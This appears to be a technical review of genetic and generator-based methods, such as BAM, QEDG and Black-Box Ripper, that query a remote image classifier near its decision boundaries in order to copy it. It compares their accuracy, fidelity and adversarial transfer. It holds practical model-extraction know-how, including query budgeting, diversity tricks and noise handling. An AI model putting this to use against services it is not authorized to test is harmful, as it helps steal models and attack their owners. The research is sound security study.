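The parents are (2, 2) and (−3, −1). Their midpoint, (−0.5, 0.5), has a cross-entropy of 1.180, which is better (lower) than either parent's. A midpoint won't always beat both parents, but here it can't do worse than their average, 1.554, because cross-entropy to a fixed target is convex when the logits are linear in the input. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, whose logits are generally not linear in the input.

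Uniform crossover does worse. With two features, it copies one of the parents half the time. Otherwise it produces (2, −1), with a cross-entropy of 1.837, or (−3, 2), with 2.466, both worse than either parent. One-point crossover has only one place to cut, so it gives the same two children.

Mutation then adds random noise to the midpoint. In the original population, x₁ runs from −3 to 4 and x₂ from −3 to 3, so BAM's rule allows noise of up to 0.7 on x₁ and 0.6 on x₂. If the draws are 0.3 and −0.4, the midpoint becomes (−0.2, 0.1). The classifier returns 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the cross-entropy falls to 1.106, almost the minimum. The opposite draws give (−0.8, 0.9) and raise the cross-entropy to 1.330, an increase about twice as large as the decrease from the first draws. Slightly fewer than half of all possible draws lower the cross-entropy. In a real run, the algorithm would send only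 the mutated child to the classifier and would not need to score the midpoint.

BAM's fitness function would give a different result, ranking (2, 2) above the midpoint because its highest score is lower (0.468 against 0.506). A searcher who wants two-way ties should also prefer (2, 2), which lies exactly on the boundary between the first two classes, whereas the midpoint's leading class is ahead by 20 percentage points. Crossover has therefore moved the search closer to its uniform target but away from an exact tie between two classes. The mutated child (−0.2, 0.1) is fitter than (2, 2) under both measures, with a highest score of only 0.378.

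The example also shows how quickly averaging can shrink a population. With only two parents and λ = 1/2, all six children start from the same midpoint and differ only by their mutations. They must lie in a 1.4 by 1.2 rectangle, so their span in each dimension is at most a fifth of the original population's. BAM's noise shrinks with the spans, to at most 0.14 and 0.12 in the next generation.

A run with thousands of parents would shrink more slowly, and the searcher could use it to test whether crossover is worthwhile for the classifier. The searcher could create half of each generation by mutation alone and the other half by arithmetic crossover between parents with the same top two classes, followed by the same mutation. After a few generations, the archive would show which half contained more near-ties and which reached more pairs of classes. This comparison would use no additional queries,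 and the searcher could then produce more children with the better method.

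## Building a varied query set and spotting a failed run

A query set can have an almost perfect average cross-entropy and still reveal little about the classifier. Suppose a clothing classifier with ten classes receives two sets of 1,000 queries. Every query in set A is a near-copy of one exact tie between "coat" and "shirt". The queries in set B lie near 40 different class boundaries, and their top two scores are typically 0.55 and 0.45. The average cross-entropy against a two-way tie is 0.693 for set A, the lowest possible value, and 0.698 for set B. Set A scores better, but it reveals almost nothing about the other 44 pairs of classes.

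### Four measures to report together

The share of ambiguous outputs shows whether the search reached the decision boundary. It requires a threshold, such as a gap of at most 0.1 between the top two scores, which should be set before the run. Sets A and B could both score 100%, so variety needs separate measures, and these should cover only the ambiguous queries. If they cover the whole archive, the random first generation can make it look varied while the last generation makes it look ambiguous, even if all the near-ties are alike.

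The number of class pairs covered is counted from the top two classes of each ambiguous query. This count can make a lopsided set look varied. If 90% of the near-ties belong to one pair and the rest are spread evenly over the other 44, the count is still 45, the maximum. The effective number of pairs, which is e raised to the entropy of the pairs' shares, is only 2.0 in this case.

Distance between queries can be averaged over all pairs or measured from each query to its nearest neighbour. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists the all-pairs average among the diversity measures in use, and *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour distance to compare archives of images. Nearest-neighbour distance exposes copies better. With 500 near-copies at each of two ties 10 units apart, the average distance over all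 pairs is about 5, but the nearest-neighbour distance is close to zero.

Either version needs a baseline, because independent noise alone puts some distance between images. If two 784-pixel children of the same parent each receive noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, they end up about 2.3 apart, compared with 11.4 for two unrelated random images. Nearest-neighbour distances also shrink as a set grows, so comparisons should use samples of equal size.

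To count surviving ancestors, the searcher numbers each random starting input and passes that number on to its children. With crossover, a child can take either parent's number at random. *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?* (2021) illustrates what ancestry adds by comparing a population of five closely related kinds of candidate with a population of only two kinds that share a distant common ancestor. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) cites evidence that, in many settings, runs with more diverse ancestry are more likely to find a high-quality solution. Finding a high-quality solution is a different goal from covering a boundary, and separate lineages can still converge on the same tie. But the count requires no queries, and a sharp fall in it is an early warning.

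### Why BAM's search moves towards junctions

A search can miss most of the boundary between two classes even if it produces no near-copies. BAM's fitness function rewards a low top score, so the population moves away from two-class ties and towards points where more classes meet. Biton Dor and Mirsky call this movement boundary traversal.

The strength of this pull depends on where the candidate is. In a model with logits x₁, x₂ and 0, the first two classes tie for the top score when x₁ and x₂ both equal some positive number a, and each then scores 1/(2 + e^−a). Moving along this boundary from a = 5 to a = 4 lowers the top score by only 0.003. An imbalance of about 0.01 in the log-odds of the two leading classes would cancel that gain, so mutation moves candidates more or less at random here. Moving from a = 1 to a = 0, where all three classes tie, lowers the top score by 0.089, so selection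 moves the population toward the three-way tie.

The archive first fills with two-class ties found along the population's path, then with a growing cluster around the junctions. Biton Dor and Mirsky judge BAM by the quality of the surrogates, which doesn't show how many boundaries a run reached or how evenly it covered them.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, encountered a similar problem without using a genetic algorithm. They train a generator to produce images for which a surrogate's scores have low variance. They note that this objective alone yields only images at the junction of the classes, so they add a term that pushes images of the same class apart and spreads them along the two-class boundaries.

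A different fitness function can also remove the pull toward junctions. The gap between the logarithms of the top two scores is zero everywhere on a boundary, so minimizing it favors no part of the boundary. Minimizing cross-entropy to a two-class target moves the search away from junctions. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy falls from 1.10 at the junction (a = 0) to 0.70 at a = 5. Neither function prevents the search from producing near-copies of the same query.

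### Keeping the population spread out

Giving each class pair its own target protects pairs that are hard to reach. Weißl and colleagues define the target over a chosen set of classes, so their method can be run once for each pair. A single run can offer similar protection by reserving places among the parents for each pair. With 6,000 parents and 45 pairs, the algorithm would keep the best 133 candidates from each pair and fill any unused places with the best of the rest. Candidates from one boundary then can't fill every place, but the candidates kept for each pair can still be near-copies of each other.

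Fitness sharing reduces the fitness of candidates in crowded areas. In the usual form, the algorithm divides a candidate's fitness by the sum, over the whole population including itself, of

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α for d < σ, and 0 otherwise,

where d is the distance to the other candidate, σ is the sharing radius and α sets the shape. A candidate with a fitness of 0.99 and 99 exact copies falls to 0.0099, well below an isolated candidate with 0.6. *Genetic Algorithms for multimodal optimization* (2015) also describes clearing, which leaves the winner of each neighbourhood its fitness and sets that of others to zero. Both methods require positive fitness values. With negative cross-entropy, dividing by 100 turns −0.7 into −0.007, so sharing would favor the most crowded candidates, and clearing would give the losers the best fitness of all. Raising e to the power of the negative cross-entropy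 avoids this.

Crowding instead makes each child compete with a similar member of the parent generation and keeps only one. In deterministic crowding, the fitter one survives. This protects a boundary with few candidates, because those candidates don't compete with candidates elsewhere. Like elitism, however, crowding can slow movement along the boundary.

Theory supports crowding and sharing on TwoMax, a much simpler problem with two equally good solutions, a string of all ones and a string of all zeros. According to *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022), a standard search that removes exact duplicates still very probably loses one of them, whereas deterministic crowding with μ candidates finds both with probability 1 − 2^(1−μ). That is 50% for two candidates and 99.8% for ten. The chance of failure matches the chance that all the random starting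 strings are closer to the same solution. Crowding can therefore preserve a group that already exists, but it isn't a reliable way to find a missing class.

For fitness sharing, *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) reports that a population of two usually fails to find both solutions efficiently, while a population of three or more succeeds. These results may not carry over to a decision boundary, which is a continuous surface rather than two peaks. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a survey of such proofs, finds that methods effective on one problem can be ineffective on another.

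### DeepMetis and its selective archive

Another remedy is to keep a second, selective archive beside the full record of queries and add a candidate only if it differs enough from those already there. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) presents a test generator built around such an archive. It searches for inputs that a model handles correctly but a deliberately damaged version of the model gets wrong. For classifiers, its first objective is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, summed over several damaged versions. Its second objective is the distance to the nearest archived input, which rewards candidates that differ from what the search has already found.

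The rule for adding inputs to the archive depends on the data. For handwritten digits, a new input competes with archived ones that started from the same seed image. For eye images, from which the model predicts gaze direction, the tool adds an input if its distance from the nearest archived one exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the two compete for one place. Riccio and colleagues recommend setting the threshold above the smallest distance within a random selection of diverse inputs, then adjusting it according to the size and variety of the resulting archive.

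The threshold determines how far a lineage must move before it can add a second query to the set. If each mutation adds noise of up to 0.1 to each of 784 pixels, g mutations without selection move a candidate about 1.6√g units from its ancestor. At a threshold of 4, a lineage would need about seven generations.

In every generation, DeepMetis also replaces part of its population with new inputs from randomly chosen seeds. It removes inputs that the undamaged model gets wrong and a random number of the worst remaining candidates, up to 10 out of 100 for digits. A search for ambiguous queries could choose seeds from class pairs missing from the selective archive. Unlike the complete restarts that Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest, this lets the rest of the population continue along the boundaries it has reached.

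Riccio and colleagues started from test sets that they had deliberately weakened. Adding an average of 19 generated digits raised the average rate at which the tests exposed the damaged models from 2% to 89%. For gaze, adding an average of 517 generated eye images raised it from 29% to 68%. These results show that a small selective archive can be useful, but not how much of the gain came from selecting for distance. The only evidence they give on that question is that their changes to the standard algorithm produced more diverse solutions in preliminary experiments.

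### DeepGD and the set as one individual

A genetic algorithm can also treat a whole set of queries as one individual, so that fitness measures the quality of the set. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) does this to choose 100, 300 or 500 test images from a larger pool, maximizing the set's average uncertainty and its diversity. It measures uncertainty with the Gini score, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0 for complete confidence, 0.5 for an exact two-way tie and 0.9 for a ten-way tie. Like BAM's fitness, the Gini score is therefore higher for ties among more classes.

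DeepGD measures the diversity of a set of images using features from a pretrained network. Each image's feature vector becomes a row of a matrix F, and the determinant of F·Fᵀ is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is sin²θ, which is 1 for perpendicular vectors, 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0 for exact copies. The determinant is also zero whenever the set has more images than there are features, so it can compare sets of a few hundred queries but not an archive of 600,000.

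DeepGD evolves 700 candidate sets of images over 300 generations. Crossover sorts the images in both parent sets by uncertainty and joins the more uncertain parts, replacing any duplicates with random images. Mutation takes the 2% of a set's images with the lowest uncertainty and replaces the half of them that contribute least to diversity. The search produces sets that trade off uncertainty against diversity, and DeepGD picks the one closest to the best value of both.

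Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that counting errors is misleading, because many errors can have the same cause. They group misclassified images with similar features and count each group as one fault. On average across their six combinations of model and dataset, random sets of 100 images revealed 12% of the faults that a set of that size could reveal. Sets of the images whose highest class scores were lowest revealed 44%, and sets chosen by DeepGD revealed 47%. Selecting by Gini score alone produced the least diverse sets of any black-box method in 11 of 18 comparisons.

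Most of the improvement over random selection therefore came from uncertainty, and diversity added a few percentage points. Even that figure may slightly overstate DeepGD's gain from diversity, because the same network supplied the features for measuring diversity and for grouping the errors. But the pools were ordinary test images, which already varied. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expect diversity to help more in more redundant datasets, and an archive full of parents and their children is likely to be more redundant.

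Applying this method while generating new inputs would take 70,000 queries to score 700 sets of 100. It makes more sense to run an ordinary genetic search first and then choose the set from the ambiguous queries in its archive. The archive already contains their scores, so the selection requires only computing time, which was between 200 and 850 seconds in the published experiments.

### Diagnosing a failed run

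The measures show that a run is failing, but the remedy depends on the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all candidates have equal fitness | Saturated or rounded scores | Count distinct score vectors, then run a halving search between two inputs with different labels | Correct the value range and start from inputs near the crossing |
| Most near-ties soon share one class pair and a few ancestors | Selection is too strong, or crossover averages away variety | Plot pairs and ancestors by generation | Keep more parents, reserve places for each pair, or restart from other seeds |
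| Near-ties multiply while feature values leave the range of real inputs | The search doesn't clip its mutations | Clip 100 near-ties to the known range and query them again | Clip before every query and discard the invalid results |
| Only inputs that resemble static are ambiguous | A raw encoding allows many unnatural inputs | Run halving searches between real inputs with different labels | Make bounded changes to real seeds, or search latent vectors |
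| The same query returns different scores | The service adds noise, or the model has changed | Repeat 20 fixed queries ten times, then again an hour later | Average repeated scores, or start again if the model has changed |

When fitness is flat, the halving search helps show whether the cause is the starting population or the model. If it finds intermediate scores, the boundary is reachable and the population was just too far from it. If the scores jump from 1.00 to 0.00 even between almost identical inputs, the model may be a decision tree or have a very steep boundary. In that case, distance to the nearest input with a different label guides the search better than the scores do.

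Fitness that varies only slightly can also hinder the search. When DeepMetis used one damaged gaze model instead of five, its average detection rate dropped from 68% to 40%. Riccio and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow range of values that a single model produces. Someone querying a single remote model can't add others in the same way, but they can widen the range by taking the logarithm of the runner-up score if the service reports enough decimal places.

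Early collapse is easy to confuse with ordinary convergence. At BAM's selection rate, one candidate's copies could fill a population of 20,000 in about eight generations even if the scores were sound. A run needs intervention when the numbers of ancestors and pairs both fall quickly while near-ties become more common. A loss of ancestors alone may be harmless if the surviving lineages are still spreading along different boundaries.

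Noise-like inputs are a problem mainly for testers, so Merabishvili and colleagues judge boundary tests by validity as well as diversity and fault detection. They compared two ways of searching an image generator's latent space and found that mixing latent vectors and locating the boundary by binary search did better on all three criteria than using random truncated vectors. This suggests that testers can sometimes gain realism without losing variety, at least when a suitable generator exists.

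### When a repeated query returns different scores

Selection makes random noise look like progress. Suppose that 1,000 candidates all have a true top score of 0.70, and that the service adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the lowest reported top score will be about 3.24 × 0.05 = 0.16 below the true one, or near 0.54. That looks almost like a tie, but querying the same candidate again would return 0.70 on average.

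The same thing happens in archives that keep the best solution of each kind. The search method MAP-Elites divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps one solution per cell, usually after evaluating it once. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains that a lucky evaluation can put a solution in the wrong cell or let it displace a better one, so the archive's coverage and quality look higher than they are. If the cells were class pairs, noise could make an image that the classifier confidently labels "coat" look like a tie between "coat" and "shirt". *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) distinguishes the "illusory" archive that a search returns from the corrected archive after re-evaluation. A searcher should calculate the four diversity measures on the corrected archive.

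Repeating every query from the start would be wasteful. If the noise and the candidates' true scores both have a standard deviation of 0.05, then on average half of a candidate's apparent lead over the population mean is due to noise. Selecting on the noisy scores still gives 71% of the improvement that exact scores would give. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) found that repeated sampling before admission to the archive performed surprisingly poorly, because it excluded brittle new solutions that could have become useful parents. Adding varied solutions first and rechecking them later was more promising.

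For ambiguous queries, the searcher can select on single scores during the run and then requery the finalists. Querying the best 50 of 1,000 candidates 16 more times each takes 800 queries, compared with 16,000 for all 1,000. Averaging 16 scores reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.0125. The average should exclude the original score, since the candidate became a finalist partly because that score was lucky.

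### When to stop

Most published searches run for a fixed number of generations. DeepMetis used 1,000 generations for digits and 100 for gaze, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose 300 after seeing when fitness levelled off on several datasets. A fixed limit makes methods easier to compare, but it can waste queries if the run stops finding anything new.

The number of newcomers is a better signal than average fitness. Newcomers are ambiguous queries far enough from every entry in the selective archive to be added to it. Two generations of 20,000 queries could have the same average fitness even if one produced 2,000 newcomers, or one per 10 queries, and the other produced only 100, or one per 200.

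The searcher can compare the number of queries per newcomer in the current run with the number in a fresh run. For example, a fresh run with a population of 20,000 might need ten generations to reach the boundary and then produce 2,000 newcomers in each of the next five. That is 300,000 queries for 10,000 newcomers, or 30 queries per newcomer. The current run is worth continuing while it needs fewer queries per newcomer than that, which means at least 667 newcomers per generation with the same population. Averaging over three generations prevents one bad generation from ending a useful run.

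Later restarts will probably rediscover some of the same boundary, so the searcher should update the estimate of how many new queries a restart will find after each one. Someone who needs only 50 nearly tied queries can stop once repeated classifier calls confirm them. Otherwise, the search should end when the new queries expected from another restart don't justify the calls it would use, or when the remaining budget is only enough to check the final candidates.

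## How well ambiguous queries copy a model

The main evidence that ambiguous queries help with model extraction (copying a remote model) comes from BAM. Its surrogates reached 73.5% to 86.3% accuracy on three image datasets without any real images, but the experiments do not show how much of this accuracy came from ambiguity. In later work, surrogates trained on public photographs came closer to their originals with fewer queries.

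### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the original, whether or not the original is right. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) use these definitions in *Attackers Can Do Better* and add a third measure, joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models label correctly. Fidelity minus joint accuracy is the share on which both models make the same mistake.

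Someone who wants a cheap replacement for a paid service needs accuracy, while someone who wants to study the original's mistakes, or find inputs that fool it, needs fidelity. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If the original and the copy are both 90% accurate, they agree on 80% of images when they err on different ones and on 100% when they make identical mistakes. In general, when the original has accuracy a and the copy has accuracy b, fidelity lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |a − b|.

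Some agreement also occurs by chance. Pei and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same label frequencies. With ten equally common classes, p_e is 0.1, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80 and 10% agreement gives zero.

Most studies report only accuracy. Of the 44 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues list, 26 don't measure fidelity, by a count of their table. They also trained 180 surrogates against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the surrogates reproduced the original's correct labels much better than its mistakes. An inaccurate original is therefore harder to copy faithfully, which matters when comparing papers that attacked different models.

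### BAM's results

Biton Dor and Mirsky used a surrogate with a different design from the original on two of the three datasets. They used a ResNet-18 to copy an 11-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST and an AlexNet (an older image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10. For the monkey photographs, both models were ResNet-18s. All the surrogates started from random weights. The paper doesn't report label agreement, so the fidelity ranges in the table are derived from the two accuracies.

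| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Accuracy of BAM's copy | 0.863 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Possible fidelity | 0.794–0.932 | 0.571–0.921 | 0.635–0.835 |
| BAM's queries | 0.62 million | 0.82 million | 1.41 million |
| Accuracy of Black-Box Ripper's copy | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Black-Box Ripper's queries | 410 million | 604 million | 86 million |

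BAM beat Black-Box Ripper, the strongest rival tested, by 3.3, 3.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The paper gives the last figure as 16.6%, which is a relative increase. These are good results for a method that starts from random noise and uses no prior information about clothes or monkeys. But the claim that BAM's accuracy is comparable to the original model's in all cases is too generous, since the monkey copy is 16.5 points behind.

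The copies were also weaker when Biton Dor and Mirsky tried three other designs for the original model. Those originals had accuracies of 83%, 81% and 77%, while BAM's copies reached 63%, 55% and 61% with a million queries each. BAM still led the best rival method by 3 to 8 points.

The paper reports that BAM needs 10 to 600 times fewer queries than existing methods, but one of those methods, Black-Box Ripper, was not designed to save queries. Bărbălău and colleagues, who developed it, say that they wanted the most accurate copy regardless of the number of queries. Black-Box Ripper evolves a separate population of 30 latent vectors for every training image, for up to 10 rounds. Even if the program reuses the scores of the 10 vectors that it keeps in each round, one image can take 230 queries. The comparison shows that BAM needs far fewer queries than Black-Box Ripper uses by default, but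 not how accurate Black-Box Ripper's copy would have been after 820,000 queries. BAM used 6 to 20 times fewer queries than DFME and DeGAN, two methods that train a neural network to generate queries.

Biton Dor and Mirsky also measure efficiency as the number of queries divided by the size of the original model's training set. They report a ratio of 4.28 for the monkeys and describe it as very close to the ideal of 1. Dividing 1.41 million by 4.28 gives about 329,000 training images, and the ratios for the three other methods in the same table give the same number. That would make a collection of ten monkey species more than six times as large as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Biton Dor and Mirsky may have counted altered or repeated versions of the same photographs, but they don't explain the figure. If the training set had 1,000 images, for example, the ratio would be 1,410,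 so the absolute number of queries is safer to cite.

### What the ablation isolates

Biton Dor and Mirsky ran an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. They compared copies from the usual version of BAM with copies from the version that selects for high confidence, and also trained copies on mixtures of the two versions' archives. Each cell below gives accuracy first, then the share of adversarial examples that transferred to the original. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. One made with the copy transfers if the original also mislabels it.

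| Queries used for training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.863 / 0.876 | 0.746 / 0.904 | 0.735 / 0.687 |
| High confidence | 0.739 / 0.746 | 0.737 / 0.889 | 0.683 / 0.482 |
| Both, at twice the budget | 0.836 / 0.915 | 0.765 / 0.922 | 0.676 / 0.584 |
| Half of each, at about the same budget | 0.832 / 0.907 | 0.744 / 0.881 | 0.607 / 0.436 |

Selecting for ambiguity rather than confidence raised accuracy by 12.4 points on Fashion-MNIST and 5.2 on the monkeys, but by only one point on CIFAR-10. Each score in the paper's main results has a margin of about one point, so the CIFAR-10 difference could easily be noise. This comparison is the most direct published test of whether a genetic search should aim for ambiguous or confident answers, because both cases use the same search method and budget.

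Biton Dor and Mirsky conclude that evolution makes BAM efficient and boundary sampling makes its copies accurate. As support, they say the high-confidence version falls to the level of Black-Box Ripper, but it scores 9 points lower than Black-Box Ripper on Fashion-MNIST and higher on the other two datasets. It keeps almost three-quarters of BAM's lead over Black-Box Ripper on CIFAR-10 and half on the monkey dataset, so much of BAM's advantage on those datasets must come from something other than seeking the boundary.

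The benefit may not come from evolution, because the table has no baseline without it. Both versions select parents, so comparing them tests the direction of selection, not whether selection is useful. To isolate the effect of selection, one could train the same surrogate on 620,000 random images, and on 620,000 images from a run that draws parents at random. If the second set did nearly as well as BAM's, most of the benefit would come from repeated mutation spreading the queries out.

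The closest thing to a random baseline is a version of CloudLeak, an earlier attack that alters images to bring them near the decision boundary. Biton Dor and Mirsky gave it one million random images for each of the two smaller datasets and two million for the monkey dataset. Its copies reached 75% on Fashion-MNIST, 19% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on the monkeys. The last two results are close to guessing, which suggests that random images alone may not be enough on harder datasets. This isn't a clean test of random queries, though, because CloudLeak uses pretrained models to alter its images, and Biton Dor and Mirsky had to write their own version because no working code was available.

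The CloudLeak results are also inconsistent. The random-image version's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is 0.67 in the text but 0.7485 in the table, which lists 0.671 for the version that starts from an auxiliary dataset. The two table entries may be swapped. BAM leads both versions by at least 11 points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect any estimate of how accurate a copy random images can produce.

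Black-Box Ripper includes the kind of ablation that BAM lacks. Bărbălău and colleagues trained copies on images from the same generators, choosing latent vectors either by evolutionary search or at random. On Fashion-MNIST, the search raised accuracy by about 2 points with their better generator and 6 to 8 points with a weaker one. On the monkeys, it added 6.6 points with a generator of cats and dogs and 12.1 with a generator of human faces. Selection therefore seems to help most when the starting images are poorly suited to the classifier. But the search used many more queries than random sampling and selected for confidence, so these gains don't measure what selection achieves with the same number of queries or what ambiguity adds.

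### Mixing confident and ambiguous queries

Biton Dor and Mirsky recommend running BAM twice, once for confident queries and once for ambiguous ones, to make adversarial examples transfer better. They generate these examples by following the copy's gradients from ordinary test images. The path starts well inside a class, where a copy trained only on boundary inputs may have inaccurate gradients. Confident queries could make the gradients more accurate at the start of the path, and ambiguous queries could do the same at the end.

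The results only partly support this advice. Mixing improved transfer on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with twice the budget, but only on Fashion-MNIST with the same budget. The paper suggests that mixing helps mainly by adding examples, but doubling the data improved accuracy only on CIFAR-10.

The monkey results are harder to explain. A copy trained on both archives had twice as much data but was less accurate than a copy trained on either archive alone. With half of each, accuracy fell to 0.607, which is 7.6 points below the high-confidence version and 12.8 below the usual version. The two kinds of data may conflict, or results may vary between training runs by more than the stated one or two points. Repeating the whole process several times, including the search, would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, a searcher with a fixed budget has little reason to expect a mixture to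 be better, and it would be better to compare a few mixtures on held-out queries before using one.

### Does transfer measure fidelity?

Biton Dor and Mirsky measure a copy's fidelity by transfer, the share of adversarial examples made with the copy that also fool the original. Transfer averaged 82% for BAM and 60% for Black-Box Ripper. Most of the difference comes from Fashion-MNIST (88% against 44%) and the monkey images (69% against 50%). On CIFAR-10, where both methods did well, the gap was only 4 points.

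But a high transfer rate doesn't require a faithful copy. Pei and colleagues tested six ways of copying a CIFAR-100 classifier, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The copies were only 16% to 22% accurate, yet 88% to 93% of their adversarial examples fooled the original when any wrong label counted as success. When the example had to produce a specific wrong label, the rate fell to 9% to 12%. These figures are for the same gradient method that Biton Dor and Mirsky used, with a similar limit on the change to each pixel (32/255 against 30/255).

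On CIFAR-10, one of the six methods produced a copy with 12% accuracy and a kappa of 0.02, so it agreed with the original barely more often than chance. But the original misclassified 47% of the adversarial examples made with that copy. Pei and colleagues attacked only images that the original had classified correctly, so its existing mistakes don't explain this. Evidently, large enough changes to an image can mislead a classifier even when the attacker knows little about its decision boundary.

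Transfer is some evidence of fidelity. In Biton Dor and Mirsky's tests, copies of the monkey classifier that performed close to guessing had transfer rates below 10%, while BAM's copy reached 69%. But a gain in transfer doesn't imply an equal gain in fidelity. Label agreement on the same test images would have been easy to measure and would have narrowed the ranges in the first table. Agreement on ordinary images may miss differences near the boundary, so it would also be useful to measure agreement on ambiguous inputs from a separate search that didn't supply the training data.

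### How the rivals score elsewhere

Researchers usually compare a new method with older ones that they have rerun themselves, and the older methods' scores can vary greatly from one paper to the next. The following table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracies in Biton Dor and Mirsky's paper with those reported elsewhere.

| Method copied or rerun | In Biton Dor and Mirsky | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Ripper | 71% | 70% to 79% in its own paper |
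| DeGAN | 69% to 70% | 60% to 81% according to Bărbălău and colleagues |
| DFME | 58% with 10 million queries | 41% with 20 million in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*; 12% with 250,000 in Pei and colleagues |
| CloudLeak | 19% and 36% | 88% with 500,000 in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* |

Black-Box Ripper's range of accuracies comes from changing the proxy data, the images used to train its generator. Bărbălău and colleagues used 90, 40, 10 or 6 classes from CIFAR-100, and the copies reached 79.0%, 76.5%, 77.9% and 69.9%. Three of these are higher than BAM's 74.6%, although both teams copied an AlexNet from the same source and report the same accuracy for it. Their surrogates differed, with Bărbălău and colleagues using a smaller AlexNet and Biton Dor and Mirsky a ResNet-18. These results don't show that Black-Box Ripper is better, because it had photographs similar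 to the original's training data and used hundreds of times as many queries. But BAM's lead in accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the rerun.

The same caution applies to the monkey results. In its own paper, Black-Box Ripper used the generator of cats and dogs to copy a classifier with 77.4% accuracy, and the copy lost only 5.8 points. In Biton Dor and Mirsky's rerun, the classifier had 90% accuracy, and Black-Box Ripper's copy lost 27 points while BAM's lost 16.5. One would expect a more accurate original to be easier to copy, so the rerun probably differed in some other important way, such as the proxy images or the training of the surrogate.

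DeGAN's published scores aren't a fair benchmark for a black-box method. As Bărbălău and colleagues point out, the original DeGAN passes gradients through the model being copied, which requires access to that model's internals. Biton Dor and Mirsky restricted DeGAN to black-box access, so the drop in its score is not surprising.

The CloudLeak results differ the most. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* reports 87.7% on a CIFAR-10 classifier, more than 50 points above either version in Biton Dor and Mirsky's paper. The original models and starting images were different, but a gap this large makes the comparison with BAM unreliable. This matters because CloudLeak is the only other method in the comparison that looks for the decision boundary. The reruns don't all favour BAM, though. DFME scored higher in Biton Dor and Mirsky's tests than in either of the other papers.

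### Boundary-seeking without a genetic algorithm

QEDG (Query Efficient Data Generation), the generator-based method of Pei and colleagues, works when the service returns only labels, because it computes ambiguity from the surrogate's scores. The two models are likely to disagree on inputs near the surrogate's boundary, and where they do, the remote model's label is used to correct the surrogate. In training, QEDG weights these disagreements five times as heavily as other examples.

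QEDG also gets more than one training example from some queries. When the surrogate and the remote model agree on an image, QEDG flips or rotates it and assumes the label stays the same. Pei and colleagues found that the labels mostly did stay the same, probably because images on which both models agree tend to be further from the boundary. The same reasoning suggests that flipping ambiguous queries and reusing their labels would be a poor idea.

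QEDG's copy of a Fashion-MNIST classifier reached 55% accuracy with 5,000 queries, and its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 44% with 30,000. The best rival reached 47% and 39% with more queries. QEDG's accuracies are far below BAM's, but BAM sent 27 times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and received full score vectors. Pei and colleagues also copied a digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure service. QEDG's copy was about as accurate after 20,000 queries as the best rival's was after 100,000.

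QEDG's ablation on CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence about how ambiguity and variety interact. It tested a loss that makes the surrogate's scores equal, a loss that pushes generated images apart, and the flips and rotations.

| Parts in use | Accuracy without flips and rotations | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity loss | 23.1% | 31.2% |
| Variety loss | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| Both losses | 38.8% | 43.8% |

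Seeking ambiguity without variety produced the worst copy. Adding the ambiguity loss to the variety loss lowered accuracy by 2.0 points without flips and rotations and raised it by 1.9 with them. Adding the variety loss to a method that already sought ambiguity raised accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points. Pei and colleagues blame the pull towards junctions between classes, and BAM's fitness function has the same pull. A genetic search differs from QEDG in many ways, so the numbers won't carry over exactly, but when time is limited, it is probably better to work on the spread of the queries before trying to make the ties more exact.

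### Public photographs and generated ones

Many classifiers recognize ordinary objects, and public images of these are easy to obtain. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* tests E³, a method that draws its queries from ImageNet. With 100,000 queries, its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 94.4% accuracy, 0.6 points below the original. On CIFAR-100, the copy reached 72.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original. BAM used eight times as many queries on CIFAR-10, and its copy was almost 8 points less accurate than the original.

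E³ uses a language model to favour ImageNet classes whose names are similar in meaning to the target task's class names, rather than looking for ambiguous inputs. Favouring these classes raised accuracy by only 0.37 points over drawing ImageNet images at random.

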